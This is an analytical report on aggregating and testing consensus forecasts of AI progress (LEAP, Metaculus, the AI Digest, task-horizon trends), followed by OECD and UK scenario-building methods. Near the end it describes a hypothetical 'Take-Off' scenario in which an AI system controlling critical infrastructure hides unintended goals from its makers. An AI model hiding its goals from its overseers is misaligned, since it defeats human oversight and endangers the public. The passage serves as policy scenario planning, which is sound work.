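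Errors in the first week were usually much smaller than in later weeks, with exceptions just after the peaks of January and July 2022. Performance dropped sharply beyond the six-week limit. The largest errors for admissions came on 5 January 2022, during the first Omicron wave, when the group was already projecting only two weeks ahead. In general, the consensus did well while the epidemic was steadily growing or shrinking and badly when it was about to turn, which is when planners most need a forecast.

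Larger collections of COVID-19 forecasts in the United States and Europe, known as forecast hubs, also found that the combined forecast beat most of its members. Part of this success is guaranteed by arithmetic. For forecasts *x₁* to *xₙ* with mean *x̄*, and an outcome *y*,

$$(\bar{x}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If three people forecast 8, 12 and 16 hours and the answer is 14, their average squared error is 14.7 and the variance is 10.7, so the squared error of the mean is 4. The mean's squared error can never exceed the members' average. The mean can easily do worse than the best member, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

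### How LEAP and Metaculus combine answers

LEAP's headline figure is the median of the experts' medians. Before calculating it, the institute removes answers whose percentiles are out of order and adjusts the weights so that each of the four professions counts for a quarter. The weights also correct for who agreed to take part. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Reducing their weight made no meaningful difference to the results.

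Murphy and colleagues also build a mixture of the panelists' forecasts by fitting a curve to each person's three percentiles and pooling the curves. They assume the shape of each curve beyond the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the mixture is least reliable for extreme outcomes. Across all the questions that asked for percentiles, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts.

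Metaculus's Community Prediction is also a median, but it gives recent forecasts more weight because users often leave a forecast standing after the news has changed. Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate as well, which gave more weight to users with good records and sharpened the result. For questions settled in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction, which is too small an improvement to justify a system that outsiders cannot easily check. Metaculus retired the second aggregate in November 2024.

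A median ignores how far away the outliers are, so one careless or mischievous answer does little harm. But it can give misleading results when forecasters form two groups. In Metaculus's example of a withdrawal, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the Community Prediction is 60%. When the middle user withdraws, it drops to 50%, which neither remaining user believes. In a larger group, the median can jump. If 51 people forecast a task horizon of 3 hours and 50 forecast 8, the median is 3. If one person then switches from 3 to 8, the median becomes 8, and a newspaper could report that experts had more than doubled their forecast even though the other 100 had not changed their minds.

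Medians also cause problems for questions with several possible answers. Metaculus warns that its medians for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes may not add up to 100%. For such questions, LEAP uses means, which always add up to 100%.

### When forecasters make the same mistake

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that they differ. Suppose that *n* forecasters all have errors of the same typical size σ and that any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. The variance of their mean is

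$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding people shrinks the second term but not the first. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them can be equivalent to more than 2. Even with a correlation of 0.2, a panel of 339 is equivalent to about five. Nobody knows the correlation among AI experts, but it is unlikely to be close to zero because they read the same papers and use the same models. LEAP found no systematic differences between the forecasts of its four professions, but this agreement is not very reassuring because the professions rely on much of the same evidence.

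All of the British models tended to project too many hospital admissions, especially near the peaks, so averaging them also gave forecasts that were too high. The models were designed to forecast only four to six weeks ahead, so they also missed the later pattern of waves roughly every ten weeks, and adding another model of the same kind would not have helped.

METR's chart is the obvious shared source for AI forecasts. Forecasters who start from it would all inherit any systematic error in the human task times, and polling more of them would only make the interval around the wrong number look more trustworthy. A 2026 LEAP survey asked panelists to forecast METR's measurement itself. An error in the human times matters less there because it affects both the forecast and the result, but it still matters when someone uses the forecast to predict how AI will perform at work.

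Forecasters can also copy each other. If everyone moves halfway towards the published median, the spread of opinion halves but the median is no more accurate. To limit this, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens. An informal check in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* found little evidence of herding on the platform, and no sign that it grew with the number of forecasters. It did find that users favour the exact median, even after allowing for their preference for multiples of five. These users may be copying the median, or they may agree with it.

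### AI forecasters in the pool

AI systems now submit forecasts too and can answer thousands of questions for little money. Metaculus excludes their forecasts from its aggregates by default. LEAP uses both people and language models to rate the quality of panelists' written reasoning, but its published consensus comes from human forecasts.

An AI forecaster can be less accurate than a human crowd and still improve a weighted average of the two if its errors are different enough. If the AI's typical error is *k* times the crowd's, with *k* greater than 1, and neither is biased, adding the AI helps whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1/*k*. If the AI's errors are 25% larger than the crowd's, the limit is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the best mixture gives the AI a weight of 29% and reduces the crowd's typical error by about 5%.

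The correlation may well be high, because language models learn from text that human forecasters also read, and a system that searches the web may find the crowd's forecast and repeat it. A hundred bots built on the same underlying model are closer to one forecaster than to a hundred, so an organiser who counts each bot equally could give a single company's model more weight than all the human forecasters. However, the developers of one forecasting system reported that averaging its answers with a human crowd's gave better Brier scores than either alone. They also noted that averaging made the crowd's answers more extreme for unlikely events. Some of the gain may therefore have come from correcting the crowd's underconfidence, which a mathematical adjustment could have done without any AI.

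An organiser can separate the two explanations by sharpening the human forecast first and then testing whether the AI still improves it. The AI should answer without access to the crowd's forecast, and bots that share an underlying model should count as one. Until a platform has run this test on enough settled questions, a sensible policy is to exclude bots from the headline figure and publish a second figure that includes them.

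### Checking the result and publishing the disagreement

A consensus should not depend heavily on who happened to take part. In *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*, Manley, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this for R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The modellers gave all models equal weight. They could not score past estimates or give more weight to teams with better records, because nobody can observe R directly. They also rejected the common practice of giving more weight to models with narrower intervals, because a confident model is not necessarily accurate.

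Unlike the mixture the group used for hospital admissions, this method treats each model's estimate as the sum of a common average, a model-specific deviation and ordinary statistical error. The group published a 90% interval for the common average, rounded outwards to one decimal place. Such an interval narrows as more models are added, even if their estimates differ as much as before. If the models' deviations from the average have a standard deviation of 0.15, four models give an interval of at least ±0.12 and thirteen give one of at least ±0.07. The narrower interval is justified only if the additional models' errors are independent of the others'.

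Manley and colleagues recalculated R for two dates, first giving equal weight to each type of data and then to each type of model, and the results barely changed. Using only the models run inside government also made little difference for most of 2021, except to widen the interval. The results diverged in July, when the government set shrank to four models and then to two, compared with 13 and 11 in the full set. The researchers concluded that the method is robust with more than five models.

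A stable average can hide a serious disagreement. In late September 2021, the models fitted to case counts estimated R at between 0.98 and 1.15, which suggested the epidemic was growing, while those fitted to hospital data estimated it at between 0.80 and 0.93, which meant it was shrinking. Either group could plausibly have been wrong, because case counts depend on who gets tested, and hospital admissions lag behind infections and reveal little about infections among the young. An official who knew about the split, which the combined range did not show, could have asked whether infections were rising among schoolchildren, who seldom need hospital treatment.

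During the epidemic, the British government published only the combined hospital projections, although policymakers could see the individual ones. Manley and colleagues recommend making both available in future. LEAP partly does this by reporting the spread of forecasts alongside the median. Its median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the middle half of experts' medians runs from 9% to 30% and the middle half of the mixture runs from 7% to 35%. The median probability that AI will solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. Planners who saw only the 60% would think that most experts were unsure, when many were fairly confident in opposite directions.

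AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends never summarizing such a survey with only the year by which experts give advanced AI a 50% chance. Its shortest suggested summary gives two points on the probability curve, and a fuller one adds the range of the middle half of responses. If forecasters fall into two camps, the publisher should also report each camp's size and the assumption that divides them. For the task horizon, the publisher might report how many forecasters expect the 89-day trend to continue, how many expect a return to 196 days, and what value each group predicts for the next model METR tests.

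## Testing consensus forecasts of AI against results

Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a system can do. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast the use of AI or the harm it does, because few forecasting questions on these topics have closed. A forecast of human-level AI may take decades to score.

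### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and finished in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had closed. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI.

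| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave these four results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress, but the results count as fewer than four independent tests because the same advance in language models led to all of them.

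The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

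The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula but no evidence that it beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favors both formulas. Even so, a panel's forecast of AI is best read alongside a simple trend projection.

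### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, asked for the best score any AI system would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark built from programming contests. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that when the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% on problems from the third quarter of 2025.

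That looks like five years of expected progress in a few weeks, but the set had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's post that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems out of 15. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time.

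Luck matters more because LEAP's question counts the highest score on any set. If ten models of that ability each tried a different set, at least one would score 33% or more about 39% of the time. Some of the forecasters may have predicted a typical score instead of the highest one. The panel's forecast was probably too low, but by less than it appears from the percentages.

The eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked respondents to forecast the longest 80% task horizon that any model would reach on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. When the survey opened, the longest was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two,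 with more than seven months of the year left.

The experts and the superforecasters both forecast a shorter 80% task horizon than even the slower of two trend projections. If that horizon grew from 1.5 hours in April at the rates METR found for the 50% horizon, it would reach 3.7 hours at the end of December with a doubling time of 196 days, or 10.9 hours with a doubling time of 89 days.

Checking these questions early exaggerates the panel's bias, however. A record can rise but not fall, so a forecast can prove too low at any time during the year but too high only once the year ends. Many experts may also have thought GPT-5.2's result was well within the range of possibility, if they saw a 25% chance of a LiveCodeBench Pro score above 33%.

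One of LEAP's longer-range forecasts looks less accurate. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The experts' forecast covered the three easier tiers, so this score does not formally resolve it, but the median was almost certainly too low.

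### A panel that came close

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most were early in their careers, and they expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

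| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
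| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This panel did much better on benchmarks than the 2022 tournament. Its task was easier because it looked only one year ahead and some respondents could see the scores of OpenAI's o3 model, which had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Its worst benchmark error was on Cybench. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would disclose as well as what models could do.

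### Why the long-range dates did not move closer

Long-range forecast dates can move later even while AI keeps beating short-range forecasts. On Metaculus, the date for the first "weakly general" AI system moved from 2027 to 2028 between 2025 and 2026. This could happen without users becoming more pessimistic about AI progress. Someone who thinks the event is equally likely in every year, and then sees a year pass without it, should move the median date exactly one year later.

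LEAP's median expert gives a much later date, 2050, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the median superforecaster gives 2047. To meet LEAP's demanding definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. More than half of LEAP's panelists must also agree that such a system exists.

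The date also assumes that a majority will agree before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. On that assumption, experts put a 25% probability on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Without it, the chance by 2050 is only 40% (80% of 50%) and does not reach 50% until about 2057, so the assumption makes AGI look several years closer than the experts think it is.

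Forecast dates depend on how a question defines general AI. In July 2026, Metaculus users forecast a weakly general system for August 2028, but a system meeting a more demanding definition for October 2032. The rules of a question can also delay an answer for reasons unrelated to AI. LEAP's median expert gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. A correct proof published at the end of 2026 could not count before the end of 2028.

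The choice of panel probably explains more of the gap between 2028 and 2050 than the strictness of the definition does. Half of the AI Digest's respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and Epoch AI takes "every task" to include physical work. That date is 20 years earlier than the one LEAP's experts gave for an easier achievement.

Another explanation is that forecasters expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that it will carry over to real work. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. This wording separates doubts about the test result from doubts about what would follow. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About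 ForecastBench* describes the same doubt in LEAP's fifth survey. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, but there was disagreement about how much that would mean.

That explanation is also incomplete, because LEAP's experts expect the benchmark trend itself to slow. Their medians put the 80% task horizon at 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2030. These forecasts imply that the horizon will double about every seven months from April to December 2026, and every two and a half to three years after that. Both forecasts are of the same measurement, so neither the definition of AGI nor the usefulness of AI at work can explain the slowdown. The panelists may have good reasons to expect it, or they may have answered two differently worded questions inconsistently, one asking for a length and the other for a year.

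Slow updating is harder to test. LEAP has asked one long-range question twice, about nine months apart: how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Such small changes are right if the news was close to what people expected. A better test is whether revisions keep going in the same direction, but that takes more than one revision. Forecasters who make full use of the news cannot know which way they will revise next, so a panel that moved upwards four or five times in a row would almost certainly be reacting too slowly.

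Planners also cannot use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on closed questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025.

### Adoption and harm

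The AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, even though most people would have considered them AI enthusiasts. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the figure they saw by a growth rate, the old number made their forecasts too low by a factor of 1.36, and they underestimated growth by the remaining factor of 1.4. LEAP's question on working hours had a similar problem. It showed panelists an estimate that AI was assisting with 2% of hours, which a later version of the same research raised to about 4%.

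The experts may be too optimistic about self-driving taxis. Their median forecast is that the taxis will provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland forecasts 2.2%, roughly a doubling each year, because companies must build the cars and deal with regulators city by city. The forecasts for 2030 are much closer, with Mayland expecting 17% and the experts 20%. The 2027 result will help show whether AI experts overestimate how fast people adopt new capabilities. So far, the only evidence on adoption is a revenue forecast that was far too low, and several other questions remain open.

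There is almost no record of how well consensus forecasts have predicted harm from AI. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But three questions are too few to tell whether the panel was poor or unlucky, and a developer's rating describes what a model could do rather than any damage it has done.

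LEAP's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about harm itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives two forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, one if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and one if it is rapid. These losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The last column of the table below extends that growth.

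| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress | Growth of 2022–2025 continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

Experts therefore expect losses to grow more slowly in the long run than they have recently, even if AI progresses rapidly. Their forecasts of the task horizon were similar, and these could be wrong in the same way. But three years of growth is a weak basis for a projection, and the recorded losses also depend on how many victims report to the FBI. Analysts can score the first of these forecasts in 2027.

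Other forecasts of harm will take much longer to score. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If it happens, experts give a 25% chance that it will be in 2031 or earlier, so the overall chance by then is about 16%. Five years without such an event would be only weak evidence against the forecast. Waiting is nearly useless as a test of forecasts of global catastrophe. If one forecaster gives a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 1%, and nothing happens, the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.01.

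The exact wording of these questions also affects which events count. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released them. A planner who cares about losing access to a model should still treat the order as a warning, even though the question remains open.

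The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports LEAP's tenth survey, conducted from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Most of its forecasts are for 2030 or later, so few can be scored soon. One exception is a forecast that American chatbot users would want an average of about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. Metaculus's Brier score for 2021 covers many subjects, so it does not show how accurate its forecasts about AI were.

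### Correcting a known bias

Suppose a panel gives each of a set of events a 20% chance, and 35% of them happen. An analyst can correct this by multiplying the panel's odds by a constant. The odds were 0.25 and should have been 0.54, so the constant is 2.15, and a new forecast of 10% becomes 19%. Sharpening would lower these forecasts, which are already too low.

The same method can be applied to benchmark scores that run from 0 to 100%. The analyst converts each forecast and result to the logarithm of its odds, finds the average error on past questions and adds it to the next forecast. This can make forecasts less accurate, as it does in the AI Digest survey. The panel's forecasts were too low on three of the four benchmarks with percentage scores, but correcting each forecast using the errors on the other three increases the average miss from 10 percentage points to 12. The forecast for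 SWE-bench Verified, already too high at 88%, rises to 93%, and the nearly perfect one for FrontierMath rises from 40% to 49%.

The analyst should therefore apply only part of the average error when there are few past questions. If the average error is *ē*, the errors have a standard deviation *s* over *n* questions, and τ is the size of bias that seemed plausible beforehand, a standard formula for the correction is

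$$c = \bar{e} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}$$

For the four benchmarks, the average error *ē* is 0.27 and *s* is 0.68. With τ at 0.3, the analyst should apply 44% of the average error, which raises a 60% forecast to 63%, rather than the 66% that applying the full error would give. The fraction should be smaller if the past errors share a cause, as they did in the 2022 tournament.

Like sharpening, a correction can go out of date if forecasters start to correct themselves, and LEAP plans to show panelists how accurate their past forecasts were. An analyst also should not carry a correction from one subject to another. The tournament's participants were too low on AI and too high on climate technology, and the AI Digest's respondents were too low on revenue and too high on public concern. An upward correction learned from benchmarks is not justified for forecasts of deaths or cybercrime.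 When the direction of the bias is uncertain, it is safer to widen the interval without moving the median.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives both the experts' raw median forecasts and calibrated versions for six events, so readers can see how much calibration changed each forecast.

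## Building long-range scenarios from assumed ranges

When a forecast looks too far ahead for past accuracy to be much help, analysts have to choose the range of outcomes themselves. Some apply several growth rules to a measured trend. Others list the critical uncertainties, combine their possible outcomes and write a story for each combination that makes sense. Analysts can also build a mathematical model, give each input a range of values and run the model thousands of times. With any of these methods, analysts set the width of the range by judgement, and that width often depends on one or two assumptions that are easy to miss.

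### Four growth rules

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents the OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030. Each scenario has a growth rule that starts from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 had an 80% task horizon of 26 minutes, and task horizons were doubling about every seven months.

In the scenario called Progress Stalls, the task horizon levels off at twice its current value. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. In Progress Continues, every doubling takes seven months, and in Progress Accelerates each one takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

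$$t = d\,\frac{r^n - 1}{r - 1}$$

months, or simply *dn* when *r* is 1. The table applies this formula from August 2025, with a first doubling of seven months. The results are arithmetic from the OECD's rules, not figures that it published.

| Scenario | Value of *r* | Mid-2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | none | 52 minutes | 52 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Progress Slows | 1.3 | 67 minutes | 4.7 hours | 12 hours |
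| Progress Continues | 1 | 70 minutes | 13 hours | 135 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 0.9 | 72 minutes | 34 hours | over one month |

The values in the last three rows are only five minutes apart after ten months, so nobody could have distinguished between those rules using the first year of data. By mid-2030, the value under Progress Continues is more than 11 times the value under Progress Slows.

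In the Progress Accelerates scenario, the task horizon passes one month in mid-2029. Hobbs and colleagues do not extend any of their curves beyond that length because they think the task horizon stops being a useful measure there. Their month is 43,830 minutes, a calendar month of 24-hour days. A working month is only about 167 hours, so a person working normal hours would need more than four months to put in that much time. Readers can easily miss this difference when they compare the OECD's scenarios with METR's figures.

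If the accelerating curve continued, it would reach infinity after 70 months, in June 2031, because infinitely many doublings, taking 7, 6.3, 5.7 months and so on, would fit into that time. An AI system that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have no upper limit to its task horizon, so any curve that leads to such a system has to reach infinity at some point. But the rule also makes the starting point almost irrelevant. If GPT-5's task horizon had been 26 seconds instead of 26 minutes, the task horizon in Progress Accelerates would pass one month only about ten months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be nearly three and a half years.

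### How much depends on the 10%

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show how changing it shifts the scenario's date. If each doubling were 30% faster than the last, Progress Accelerates would come about in 2027. If each were 3% faster, it would take until 2034, and with no acceleration, until 2037.

These dates all fit a threshold about 20 doublings above GPT-5, a task that would take a person more than 200 working years. The range is very different if the threshold is the one-month limit, as the last column of this table shows.

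| Each doubling takes | OECD's date for the scenario | Date when the 80% task horizon passes one month (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% less time | 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 10% less time | 2030 | mid-2029 |
| 3% less time | 2034 | early 2031 |
| The same time | 2037 | late 2031 |

The range shrinks from ten years to a little over four. Everything after 2031 comes from extrapolating the curve far beyond the task length at which Hobbs and colleagues stop trusting the measure. A planner who mainly cares about AI systems that can do month-long tasks should therefore use the last column.

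The paper also gives two values for GPT-5's 50% task horizon, 217 minutes in the text and 137 in a table. The table is almost certainly right, because METR's January 2026 revision raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% to 214 minutes, which puts the earlier estimate at about 138. The 217 probably came from misreading 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, as a single number. The error has little effect, shifting the date when the 50% task horizon passes one month by less than five months in the Progress Continues scenario.

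The seven-month doubling time matters more, since it applies only to software. Hobbs and colleagues applied the same four rules to six other kinds of task, again using METR's data. For self-driving cars, the 50% task horizon starts at 93 minutes in August 2025 and doubles every 20 months, so it would reach only about 12 hours by mid-2030 if the trend continued. For operating a computer, the horizon starts at 1.8 minutes and doubles every four months. That starting point is 76 times shorter than the one for software, yet both horizons would be close to a month by mid-2030. The trends outside software rest on less data, so planners should not put much faith in that catch-up. The comparison does show that one label, such as Progress Continues, can cover very different results in different kinds of work.

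Hobbs and colleagues relied more on published research and interviews with experts than on the growth rules, which they used to make the scenarios concrete. Some of the evidence supports Progress Continues. The computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and estimates suggest it could keep growing at that rate until about 2030, when electricity supply would begin to limit it. Other evidence points to a slowdown. The computing power used to train models to reason had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate it would soon take up all of developers' training compute. Better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023, but developers may already have found the easiest improvements.

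This evidence supports the direction of each rule but not the specific figures of 30% and 10%, so the numbers in the scenarios should carry less weight than the descriptions. The numbers and descriptions also do not always match. They are close in Progress Continues, which describes systems that do many professional tasks lasting a month and has an 80% task horizon of 135 hours. Progress Stalls describes systems that do tasks lasting hours, which fits its 50% task horizon of about four and a half hours but not its 80% task horizon of 52 minutes.

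A single growth rule also suggests that all abilities improve together. To loosen this assumption, Hobbs and colleagues rated each scenario on nine abilities, including language, social interaction and robotics, and added two variants to each. The variants of Progress Continues are an AI system that works well but cannot retain what it learns, and one that is highly capable on a computer but not in the physical world.

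### Combining critical uncertainties

A growth rule varies only the speed of progress. Planners also need to know who controls AI systems, how safe they are and how widely people use them, and no measured trend covers all of these questions. In 2023, GO-Science tried to address them by combining several critical uncertainties, with advice from more than 70 experts. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains the method, which combines expert workshops with "morphological analysis", a technique for working out which outcomes of several factors could occur together.

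The team first listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups: capability, access to AI systems, safety, use and international cooperation. It then drew an axis for each group, with an extreme outcome for 2030 at either end. At the low end of the capability axis, AI systems improve gradually and only respond to requests, under human oversight. At the high end, they set their own goals and improve themselves. Choosing one end of each axis gives 32 possible combinations.

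To reduce that number, the team checked each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or contradicted themselves. Checking pairs saves a good deal of work. Five axes have 40 pairs of outcomes between them, and ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations at once. If the team had decided that highly capable AI could not coexist with low use, for example, every scenario with both features would have gone. (It did not decide this, and one of the final scenarios has both.)

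Experts voted on the thirteen remaining combinations to help choose five that were diverse and interesting, and the team wrote a full story for each. At this stage, the team also replaced the extreme outcomes with scores from 1 to 5. GO-Science admits that using only the two extremes of each axis was unrealistic, but considered it necessary to reduce the combinations to a manageable number.

The experts did not vote on which scenarios were most likely, so the final five are not necessarily the five most likely futures. The number of bad outcomes among them also does not show how likely a bad outcome is, because GO-Science deliberately left out any scenario that was mostly favourable. It wanted to test policies, so it wrote the scenarios without any new action by the British government, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require such action.

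The UK Government updated the scenarios in June 2026. It split job loss and AI use into separate axes, bringing the total to six, and added a more optimistic scenario called Augmented Growth. The new scores are as follows.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
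| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The pairs are well chosen. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability, but in Open Frontier anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, and criminals use them for cyberattacks that last weeks. A planner who compares the two can see how much harm might come from wide access when AI improves slowly. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same capability. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and overall unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy companies replace so many workers that unemployment reaches recession levels.

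### What the British set leaves out

Six axes with five scores each allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios will have gaps. Some of the gaps in this set could mislead a planner.

The first is at the bottom of the capability axis, where a score of 1 still means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. In both scenarios with that score, progress slows only after 2028, by which time AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where a program can check the answer. The set therefore has no scenario in which capability stops near today's level. The OECD has one, and Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule it out.

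None of the five British scenarios includes a halt in AI progress, so a health service that used only them could sign a ten-year contract on the expectation of much better AI without considering one. There is some case for leaving it out, because AI systems improved a great deal between October 2025, when the OECD stopped collecting evidence, and June 2026, and the task horizon has already passed the OECD's plateau. This shows that progress did not stop in 2025, but it could still stop in 2027 if investors lost confidence or a war cut off the supply of advanced chips. The Open Frontier scenario already includes a conflict in East Asia that restricts computing power. The health service could add a sixth scenario in which progress stops at the current level of capability rather than the OECD's old one.

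The other serious gap is at the top of the capability range. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score of 5, and it also has the lowest security score. Its leading AI system controls critical infrastructure and has developed goals that its makers did not intend, which it hides. The scenario is coherent because an arms race explains both the rapid progress and the neglect of safety. But if a policy fails in Take-Off, the planner cannot tell whether it failed because AI was so capable or because AI was out of control. For instance, a system of human inspectors might work only if the AI is honest, while a tax on company profits might work in either case.

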